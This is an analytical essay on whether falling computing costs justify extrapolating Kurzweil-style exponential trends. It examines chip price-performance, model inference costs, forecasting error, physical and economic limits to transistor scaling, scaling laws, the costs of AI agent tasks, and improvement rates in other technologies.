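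Total computing power has grown much faster than price-performance, and people sometimes confuse the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (November 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Much of this growth comes from higher spending. In Epoch's price data, quarterly spending rose 16-fold, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. This spending is the N in Kurzweil's equations.

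Purchase prices also leave out the cost of using the chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as does Epoch's sales series. Epoch's series also assigns most chips a single price for as long as they are on sale, so it could miss a rise in hourly GPU rents or memory prices during a shortage.

### The price of running a model

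The third premise, that the trend extends to work done by machines, depends more on the price of a task that a machine completes than on the price of chips. The closest measure is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI used six benchmarks to track the price of the cheapest model that could match an earlier one. Prices are per million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

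Epoch estimated that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and performance levels it studied, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were all recent at the time, and Epoch was unsure they would last.

Hardware can explain only a small part of the fall in prices. If chips give 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year and prices fall 40-fold a year, other causes must contribute a factor of about 27. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, hardware accounts for about 11% of the fall. Its share is 18% for the slowest decline, 9-fold a year, and 6% for the fastest. The hardware and price figures do not cover exactly the same periods, but no plausible adjustment would make hardware the main cause.

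Better algorithms are probably the largest part of the remainder. Developers learned to train much smaller models to do what large ones did before, and to serve more users at once from the same chips. Falling profit margins also contribute, but only up to a point, since a company that charges ten times its costs can cut its price at most tenfold before it loses money. Prices that fall 40-fold a year for two years fall 1,600-fold in total, far more than shrinking margins could produce.

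The cost of work may not fall at these rates, for two reasons. First, developers can train models to do well on familiar kinds of test questions, so a small model that matches GPT-4 on a benchmark may still be worse at a job. Second, many customers switch to newer models instead of buying 2023's performance at ever lower prices. Newer models may cost more per token or use many more tokens to reason through a problem, so the average bill can rise even as the price of a fixed capability falls sharply.

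### How well such trends forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether people could have used past cost trends to predict later costs. They began with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They model the cost of each one as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

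where y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. In the usual method, a forecaster draws a trend line and expects costs to return to it. In a random walk, a bad year does lasting damage. The forecast starts from today's cost, and nothing makes up the lost ground.

If the shocks are independent and K is known, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

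K²(τ + τ²/m),

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from uncertainty about the trend itself, and it takes over at long horizons. With five past changes and a 20-year forecast, the first term is 20 and the second is 80.

Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on past data, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Years of faster or slower progress tend to come in runs, and the model matched the errors well once they allowed for this. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the same errors, which partly explains the match, although one value worked for nearly all 20 horizons.

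Their forecasts for computer hardware have wide bands. The cost of a transistor fell at a logarithmic rate of 50% a year, with K equal to 0.24. With the full model and all 38 years of data, the central forecast is for transistors to become about 150 times cheaper in ten years. The band of two standard deviations, which should contain the result about 95% of the time, runs from 15 to 1,500 times cheaper. At those rates, a dollar would buy between 31% and 108% more transistors each year. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the central forecast is 90 times cheaper, and the band runs from about 2 to 3,500 times cheaper.

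So the direction of the trend is much more predictable than its speed. Given the average decline and volatility of DRAM prices, the model implies that they will rise in about one year out of eight, possibly in consecutive years. A jump in memory prices during an AI boom would therefore be weak evidence that the long decline had ended, though several such years in a row would be stronger evidence.

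The method is mildly biased towards optimism. Farmer and Lafond found signs that technologies improved more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though they had less data for those horizons. Dropping the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved also makes the sample more favourable than the full set a forecaster might have faced. Fast-improving technologies, such as computer hardware, had the most volatile costs.

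An alternative to forecasting from time is Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units ever made, so costs fall faster when production grows faster. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Switching to Wright's law is therefore unlikely to narrow the forecast range much, and it also requires predicting how many chips the world will buy.

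## What limits further gains in computing

Anyone who extends a trend assumes its causes will persist. For decades, computing got cheaper mainly because engineers kept shrinking transistors, and until about 2004 a smaller transistor was better in almost every respect. Since then, the gains have come from a mix of sources, several of which engineers can use only once.

### Why smaller transistors used less power

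A transistor is a switch that turns a current on or off. If its area halves, twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon, which is how Moore's law works. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues described a second benefit of shrinking transistors, known as Dennard scaling. A transistor's power use falls in proportion to its area, so fitting more of them on a chip doesn't make it run hotter.

The power a transistor uses while switching is roughly

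P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every length by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by 1.4 and V² by 2, while the shorter distances let the transistor switch 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor halves, and so does area. The new chip has twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and it uses the same power as the old one.

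The supply voltage could not keep falling because transistors leak a little current even when off, and they leak more when the threshold voltage that turns them on is lower. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases this leakage at least tenfold. Slides from the US National Research Council (2011) give a lowest practical threshold of 200 to 300 millivolts and a supply voltage of at least three times that. Chips reached this range in the mid-2000s and still run at about 0.7 volts.

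With the voltage fixed, the same 1.4-fold shrink no longer reduces power per transistor if the transistor also switches faster. A chip with twice as many transistors in the same area then uses twice the power. Designers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady, but each doubling of transistors still raises a chip's power by about 40%.

### What engineers did instead

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. This helps only if the work divides into parts that can run at the same time. By Amdahl's law, if one-eighth of a task has to run in sequence, adding processors can never make the whole task more than eight times faster.

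Training and running AI models is unusually easy to split into calculations that can be done at the same time. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare a typical GPU with a typical central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. The GPU has about a third of the CPU's clock speed but does about 100 times as many calculations in each cycle, so it is about 33 times faster on work that can be split this way. This is close to the 35-fold gain that Nvidia estimated in 2017 for an image-recognition network.

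GPUs then improved greatly, mostly for reasons other than smaller transistors. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, broke down a 1,000-fold gain in the speed at which one chip runs AI models in his 2023 conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*. Later slides on the National Academies' website show the gain reaching 5,000-fold over 12 years. The table lists the sources of that gain and whether engineers can use each one again.

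| Source of gain | Factor | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 | Hardly, because few bits remain to remove |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | Only while instructions still carry much overhead |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | Yes, until size or cost prevents it |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | Only if models tolerate more zeros |
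| More silicon per chip | 2 | Yes, but it adds cost and heat |

Together, the factors produced a 4,800-fold gain, a doubling every year. Smaller transistors contributed only a factor of three, about 10% a year. Without the factors in the first two rows, the gain would have been 12-fold, or 23% a year.

Using shorter numbers is the clearest one-time gain. The energy needed for a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, so moving from 32 bits to 8 cuts that energy by a factor of 16. But according to The Next Platform, Dally thinks models will not go much below 4 bits, because accuracy starts to suffer. Even going from 4 bits to 1 would halve the number of bits only twice more.

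Packaging, which means placing several chips close together and connecting them densely, has more room to improve. A Rubin GPU, Nvidia's newest, combines 12 chips in one package, including stacks of memory. Engineers can add more layers, but each layer adds cost, and heat from the inner layers has to escape through the others.

### Atoms, heat and wires

The size of silicon atoms limits how small transistors can get. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats about every half a nanometre (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), and published estimates of the narrowest workable gate, the part that switches a transistor, range from about 0.5 to 3 nanometres. Today's transistors are much further from this limit than their marketing names suggest. Neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart in what manufacturers call a 3-nanometre process.

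Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected these estimates in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors.) They estimate that a transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, so the smallest would be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide. Shrinking from 48 to 15 nanometres in both directions would multiply density by ten, a little over three doublings. Shrinking to 2.5 nanometres would give eight or nine doublings. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected far less shrinking, to a spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037. That would raise density only 1.6-fold in 15 years unless engineers also stack transistors or save space elsewhere.

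Heat usually becomes a problem before size does. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws 700 watts through a piece of silicon slightly larger than a postage stamp. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, the company raised the power rating of its Rubin GPU from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Extra power makes a chip faster, but it also increases electricity costs and the amount of heat that must be removed.

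Much of that energy goes into moving data rather than calculating. In the figures that Ho and colleagues compile, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses over 500 times as much energy as the operation performed on it. Chips are efficient only if they reuse each number many times after fetching it.

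Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy needed to send a signal along a wire. That energy depends on the length of the wire and the square of the voltage, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has barely changed since at least 2007. Memory speed has also improved more slowly than computing speed. Epoch AI found that the computing performance of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while the speed at which they can read memory doubled every 4.1 years. After a decade at those rates, a chip would calculate about 20 times as fast but read memory only about five times as fast.

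### The least energy a computation can use

The physicist Rolf Landauer found a limit that applies to any machine that erases information. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers the entropy of the memory, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. The machine must therefore release heat of at least

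E = kT ln 2

for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the factor ln 2.) A transistor switch in a modern chip uses at least 30,000 times as much.

Real chips cannot get close to this limit, because random thermal motion would flip their bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, so they assume that one operation takes at least 30 switches, with 3,000 as a pessimistic figure. They add the energy of charging the wires, then repeat the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible range.

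The paper's central estimate of the limit on energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. The calculation assumes ordinary silicon chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat.

For comparison with a 2026 chip, Nvidia lists the Rubin GPU at 35 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second, without counting skipped zeros. At the reported 2,300 watts, that is 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the limit divided by this figure:

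log₂(4.7 × 10^15 / 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 8.3.

If each operation erases 30 bits, one for each switch in the circuit with the fewest switches, Landauer's bound is 8.6 × 10^-20 joules per operation. The dates in the table are based on the assumption that efficiency keeps doubling every two years, the historical pace for leading AI chips in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

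| Limit | Four-bit operations per joule | Doublings left | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation lower | 9.4 × 10^14 | 6.0 | 2038 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.7 × 10^15 | 8.3 | 2043 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation higher | 2.4 × 10^16 | 10.6 | 2047 |
| Landauer's bound, 30 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10^19 | 19.5 | 2065 |

The starting point makes little difference. The central estimate leaves 8.7 doublings for a full rack, which Nvidia rates at up to 227 kilowatts, and 7.4 for 16-bit operations on a single GPU.

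The pace is much less certain. In 16-bit arithmetic, the Rubin GPU does only about 23% more operations per joule than the H100. Nearly all of its advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic, in which it does almost nine times as many operations per second as in 16-bit. Nvidia chose to devote the chip's circuits to short numbers, so this comparison understates what its engineers could have achieved at 16 bits. But it suggests that the two-year doubling has depended on switching to shorter numbers, which can't go much further. If doubling instead takes three years, as Epoch AI found for an earlier and broader set of AI chips, the central estimate moves from 2043 to 2051.

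Energy efficiency eventually limits price as well. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity it uses over five years at about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, computing would be only about 11 times cheaper, because the electricity would still cost the same. A 207-fold gain in energy efficiency over the H100, their central estimate of what is possible, would raise that to about 2,200 times. At the 49% annual growth in price-performance that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, computing would reach that limit by about 2042, unless electricity became cheaper.

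### Paying for the next generation

Rising costs could stop progress before physical limits do. Thompson and Spanuth report that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory rose by 11% a year over 25 years, to about $7 billion in 2017. Most of the increase came from lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Costs rose by 13% a year when the development of each new manufacturing process is included. Chip sales grew by only about 5% a year, so each surviving manufacturer needed a larger share of the market. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s, and GlobalFoundries, one of the four, later dropped out.

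Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if these trends continued, the market could support only one such manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They took this as evidence that the trends could not continue, and expected manufacturers to slow down. Demand for AI has since brought in far more money than they allowed for. According to Epoch AI, customers were buying AI chips at a rate of $240 billion a year at the end of 2025, compared with sales of $343 billion for the entire semiconductor industry in 2016. Much of the spending on AI chips is profit for designers such as Nvidia, but it gives them good reason to pay manufacturers for the next process. Growth in spending, which drives Kurzweil's second exponential, is therefore now helping to sustain the first as well.

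Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive, provided density rises faster than the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon. If density doubles every two years and that cost rises by 13% a year, a dollar buys 25% more transistors each year. But if density grows at the 3% a year implied by the roadmap's gate spacing, transistors get more expensive whenever processing costs rise faster than that. Thompson and Spanuth expect that only important commercial customers will pay the price premium for the last rounds of shrinking.

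Research has become more expensive too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held throughout, so the growth produced by each researcher must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

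Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on whose research they count. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number would less than double the ideas they produce. Even an extreme adjustment for this, which halves the growth rate of effective research, leaves a fourfold decline in productivity.

Sustaining exponential growth in transistor counts therefore required exponential growth in research effort. On these figures, research productivity fell by about 13% with each doubling of the transistor count. If that relationship held but research effort stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four after about 15 years, and to six after about 30. Transistor counts would keep rising, but no longer exponentially. This calculation leaves open whether AI could keep research effort growing.

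### A fast lane and a slow lane

For decades most computer users benefited from the same improvements. Sales of general-purpose processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle has now reversed, with slower improvement attracting fewer buyers and leaving less money for further improvement. They put the annual improvement in CPUs at 48% during the best years of Moore's law and 8% between 2008 and 2013. Over a decade, the first rate produces a 50-fold gain and the second a twofold one. One of their two measures is an official price index, which probably understates progress, so the drop may have been smaller.

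When CPUs improve slowly, designing a specialised chip for one task makes more sense. Such a chip costs a lot to design (about $80 million with leading-edge technology in 2018), and in the past a cheap CPU would soon catch up with it. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a chip twice as fast as a CPU on its task pays off only after a million sales if CPUs improve by 48% a year, but after 81,000 if they improve by 8% a year. For a chip 100 times as fast, the number of sales required falls from 83,000 to 15,000.

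Work that suits specialised chips and has enough customers moves into what Thompson and Spanuth call the fast lane. Other work stays in the slow lane, on CPUs that improve less and less, partly because the best customers have left. AI is firmly in the fast lane, while databases are in the slow lane because, according to an expert Thompson and Spanuth spoke to, their calculations suit specialised hardware poorly. The measured price-performance of AI chips is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the rest of computing is getting cheaper. An AI system that spends much of its time searching databases or running ordinary software will improve more slowly than the chips that run its model.

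### Gains left in software

Programmers wasted much of the computing power gained through Moore's law, so they can still recover some of it. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that better software, algorithms and chip designs are the most promising source of future gains. Their main example, described in Mytton's *Paper notes*, is a four-line program that multiplies matrices. Rewriting it from Python, a convenient but slow language, in C made it 47 times as fast. Also running it in parallel and tuning it to a particular Intel processor made it 62,806 times as fast as the original.

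Waste also builds up when programmers reuse general-purpose code for narrow jobs. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, each layer of reused code is 80% as efficient as code written for the purpose. Twenty such layers make a program nearly 100 times slower than it needs to be.

These potential gains are large, but tuning a program removes its waste only once. Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Matrix multiplication is also the central operation in AI models, and AI companies have already tuned it heavily because they spend so much on it, so the biggest remaining savings from tuning are probably in ordinary software.

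New algorithms are different because nobody knows in advance how much better they can get. They have probably cut the price of matching GPT-4 far more than better chips have, which is a larger contribution to AI than Leiserson and colleagues' cautious wording suggests. For the second premise, this means the cost of a fixed AI capability could keep falling for some time after hardware progress slows. But there is no century-long record of algorithmic gains, so forecasters have much less to extrapolate from.

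### Whether a new paradigm will take over

Kurzweil replies that each of these limits applies to a single paradigm, and that another will take over. He expected this to happen by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes the next paradigm as massively parallel computing in three dimensions.

Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper after 2019 and that chips would be parallel, but he was wrong about the reason. Transistors did not shrink to a few atoms, and manufacturers kept making them smaller, introducing the 5-nanometre process in 2020 and the 3-nanometre process in 2022. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but processors remain largely flat. The AI chips of 2026 still use silicon transistors. Designers have made much better use of integrated circuits, Kurzweil's fifth paradigm, partly through one-time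 gains such as using numbers with fewer bits. No new technology has yet replaced integrated circuits as the transistor replaced the vacuum tube.

Progress since 2019 is therefore evidence against predictions that it would stop, but it does not test Kurzweil's claim that a new technology appears when the old one fails, because the old one has not failed yet. His evidence for that claim is still four earlier replacements. Candidates for the next one include optical computing, carbon nanotubes and quantum computers. In 2021, Thompson and Spanuth reported that experts thought a quantum computer versatile enough to replace ordinary ones was at least a decade away, and that the other candidates needed much more funding.

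The limit that Ho and colleagues estimate covers only present technology, so a successor technology could get past it. Landauer's bound is harder to escape because it applies to every computer that erases information. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits and recover most of the energy they use, could in principle go below it, but engineers would have to redesign chips from the circuits up.

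## Whether work done by computers improves as fast as computers

The third premise is that the work computers do gets cheaper as computing does. This may not hold even if computing keeps getting cheaper, because the price of an operation, the price of a completed task and the value of the result can all change at different rates.

Suppose a weather service spends $100 million a year: $10 million on computing and the rest on satellites, weather stations and staff. Then the price of an operation falls tenfold. If the service keeps making the same forecasts, it saves $9 million, so each forecast gets 9% cheaper. If it keeps spending $10 million on computing, it can run ten times as many operations, and each forecast costs the same as before but is slightly more accurate. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that ten times the computing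 cuts the average error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error was about 3 degrees in 2017, so this is an 11% reduction. A farmer who uses the forecast to protect crops from frost would make the same decision with either forecast on most nights.

### Steady gains from exponential computing

Thompson and colleagues compared performance with computing power in five fields over several decades.

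| Field | Growth in computing per year | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 51% | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

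Elo is a rating system for chess players in which a player rated 242 points above an opponent scores about 80% of the available points against them. The protein measure compares a predicted shape with the real one. In every field, performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing power rose tenfold, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing power.

Work done by computers can improve more slowly than computers because each further improvement can take several times as much computing. In chess, if each side has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box takes eight times as much computing.

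The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found computing data for only five systems. The oil estimate uses data from BP alone and is hard to believe. BP's growth in computing should have added about 10 percentage points a year to its drilling success rate, but in the same analysis, drilling got harder as the easy wells ran out, which lowered the rate by 14 points a year. Together, these imply that the success rate fell by four points a year for about two decades.

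In addition, some of the gains from better software are attributed to computing power, because both improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 PC, would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later.

The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. A power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by a constant percentage, fits the weather data almost as well as a cut of a constant number of degrees. Halving today's three-day error would take about 35,000 times as much computing if the cut is constant in degrees, and about 300 million times as much under the power law. With computing power growing by 40% a year, those increases would take 31 and 58 years respectively.

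### Scaling laws in AI

AI developers find similar patterns, which they call scaling laws. For training a language model, the simplest version is

L = aC^(−b),

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is the computing used in training, and a and b are constants. With b at 0.05, close to early estimates for language models, ten times the computing lowers the error by 11%. Halving it takes about a million times as much.

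Prediction error is a technical measure, and success on a task can respond more strongly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. With 100 times as much computing per answer, o1's score on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to about 80%. The odds of a correct answer went from 1 to 4 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a 16-fold rise. A formula that fits this is

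p / (1 − p) = kC^0.6,

where p is the chance of success, C is now the computing used per answer, and k is a constant. Another hundredfold increase would raise the score from 80% to 98.5%. The first hundredfold buys 60 percentage points and the second buys 18. Chess has almost the same exponent, since 242 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by four.

Extra computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by trial and reward, had a weaker effect on o1. A hundredfold increase raised the score from about 33% to about 66%, so matching the jump from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computing. Epoch AI treats that figure with caution because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's computing axis and better training methods can make the curve much steeper.

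### What a completed task costs

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of completing whole benchmarks by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens models used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science and mathematics. For software engineering, there was too little data to establish that the price fell at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

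In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of a token falls to a tenth of what it was, but improving the score by 1% takes a hundred times as many tokens, so the new best result costs ten times as much as the old one.

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that people find easy, and its published results include the cost per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of the puzzles at $26 each, and 87.5% at $4,560 each when it used 172 times the computing. People charged about $5 per puzzle. A year later, on the harder second test, ARC Prize reported that three systems scored 24% at $0.20 per task, 37.6% at $2.20, and 54% at $30. Although these were different systems, each tenfold increase in cost went with a gain of 13 or 14 points. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks,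 the top model scored 0.790 at $89.90 per task, and the runner-up 0.772 at $16.50.

Agents use far more computing than chatbots because they work in many steps and reread their earlier work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as a model answering a single reasoning question.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord estimated what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The chart measures tasks by how long they take a person. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same hourly cost as a human software engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the longest it could complete half the time. Across models, longer tasks had higher hourly costs.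 The sample was small, and Ord suspected that the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI replied that high costs at the frontier do not last, since the cost of a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. One model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025, and another needed 5 million in December. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, o3's $350 would drop below the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. Its failures at least double the cost of a finished task, which extends the wait to nine to thirteen months or more. Ord's finding therefore supports a delay between when AI can first do a job and when it is worth paying for, but probably not a lasting barrier.

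More thinking can make a task cheaper. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, presumably because it wasted fewer moves. When the test setup let it keep its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for $18,817, and neither improvement came from cheaper chips.

Some tasks also need things other than a model, such as experiments. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, which human volunteers had already made very efficient. Each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. The best agents beat that price only for roughly the first $3,000 of spending, then ran out of improvements they could find. In most runs, 70–90% of the money went on experiments rather than on the agent's thinking. METR thinks a better setup would cut this waste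 but not improve the agents' results much.

### When a small gain is enough

Small technical gains can still have large economic effects. In Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the argument starts with a task of many steps in which any error ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish half the time has

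H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy H is 69, and at 99.9% it is 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, while the model could finish tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but among those that answered without reasoning beforehand, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Their accuracy per step also declined, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes led them to make more. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

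The formula also gives the computing that longer tasks require. When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error rate falls in proportion to C^(−0.6), as in the o1 example, H grows as C^0.6, and tasks ten times as long require 46 times the computing. With an exponent of 0.3, they require about 2,200 times as much. In both cases, task length grows much faster than the logarithm of computing but more slowly than computing itself.

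Prices have thresholds too. A firm that pays a person $5 for a task has no reason to use a machine that does it equally well for $5.20, but it may switch completely at $4.80, so a small improvement can automate the whole task. But later improvements save less and less, unless lower prices lead people to buy much more. Cutting the cost from $5 to 50 cents saves $4.50 per task, and the next tenfold cut saves only 45 cents.

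The effect on the economy depends on how these thresholds are spread. If every tenfold increase in computing pushes about the same number of jobs past their thresholds, automation advances steadily even though computing grows exponentially. If most jobs need the same missing ability, such as working reliably for weeks, one advance could automate many of them at once. People who expect a sudden change after AGI are implicitly assuming that most jobs share a missing ability.

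Longer tasks may also be worth more per hour. A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* objects to assuming that a task that takes twice as long is exactly twice as valuable. A complete working product, for example, can be worth far more than its separate parts. However, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an agent with an eight-hour time horizon may not be able to do a professional's day of work. The test tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and their lengths are based on how long they take people with little knowledge of the project, such as new hires.

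### Sequencing, solar panels, batteries and drugs

Kurzweil expects many other goods to become information technologies and to improve like them. The record so far is mixed.

| Technology | Long-run change | Changes of pace |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Cost per genome has halved about every 15 months since 2005 | Fell about a thousandfold from 2007 to 2011, but only a little more than halved from late 2015 to 2022 |
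| Solar panels | Cost per watt has halved about every six years since 1975 | Stalled in the mid-2000s, when silicon was scarce, then fell by more than 80% in the 2010s |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | Price halved about every four years from 2010 to the early 2020s | Rose in 2022 as lithium became more expensive |
| New drugs | Research cost per approved drug doubled about every nine years from 1950 to 2010 | Levelled off after 2010 |

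DNA sequencing improved as fast as computing over the whole period only because of one burst of unusually rapid progress, when machines began to read millions of DNA fragments at once. Solar panels and batteries improved more slowly, and shortages of raw materials interrupted their progress.

Drug development became more expensive for sixty years while computing became far cheaper, a trend researchers call Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Chemists had better simulations and could test far more compounds, but most candidate drugs still failed in people, and companies had to run long clinical trials to find out. AI may now design better candidates, and protein-folding programs already do work that once took months in a laboratory, but these tools don't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for three years.

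Robots have no comparable price series, partly because a welding arm and a walking robot do different jobs. A robot's controller can improve as fast as other computers, but its motors, gears and batteries are more like the energy technologies that Koh and Magee found improving by 3–13% a year.

Christopher Magee and co-authors made the widest comparison, using 73 measures of performance in 28 technologies. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), all of them improved exponentially, but at very different rates. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives the range as 3.1% to 65% a year, which means performance doubles in about 22 years for the slowest technology and in little more than one year for the fastest.

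### Why some technologies improve faster

The answer depends partly on whether a smaller product can do the same job. A bit of information is just as useful in a transistor a thousand times smaller, so engineers can keep shrinking the device that holds it. DNA sequencing machines improved so quickly because they could get the same data from smaller and smaller spots of DNA. Solar panels and robot arms can't shrink as far, because a panel has to cover enough ground to catch the sunlight and an arm has to be strong enough to lift the load.

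The number of connections between parts probably also matters. Suppose a new design for one part works only if every part it touches can accept the change, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. Half of new designs succeed if the part touches one other part, but only one in 32 succeeds if it touches five. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* lists both explanations but describes them as conjectures.

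Patents give some indirect evidence. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes work by Triulzi and Magee, who found that the fastest-improving technologies tend to build on patents at the centre of the whole citation network. These technologies may be able to borrow more ideas from other fields. But the 28 technologies are a small sample for testing such theories, and a correlation between central patents and faster improvement does not show which causes which.

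### Wright's law

Moore's law and its relatives describe improvement over time but leave its cause open. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, suggests that producers learn by doing:

cost = aX^(−w),

where X is the total number of units ever made, and a and w are constants. Each time total production doubles, cost falls by the same percentage. For solar panels that percentage is about 20, which makes w about 0.32.

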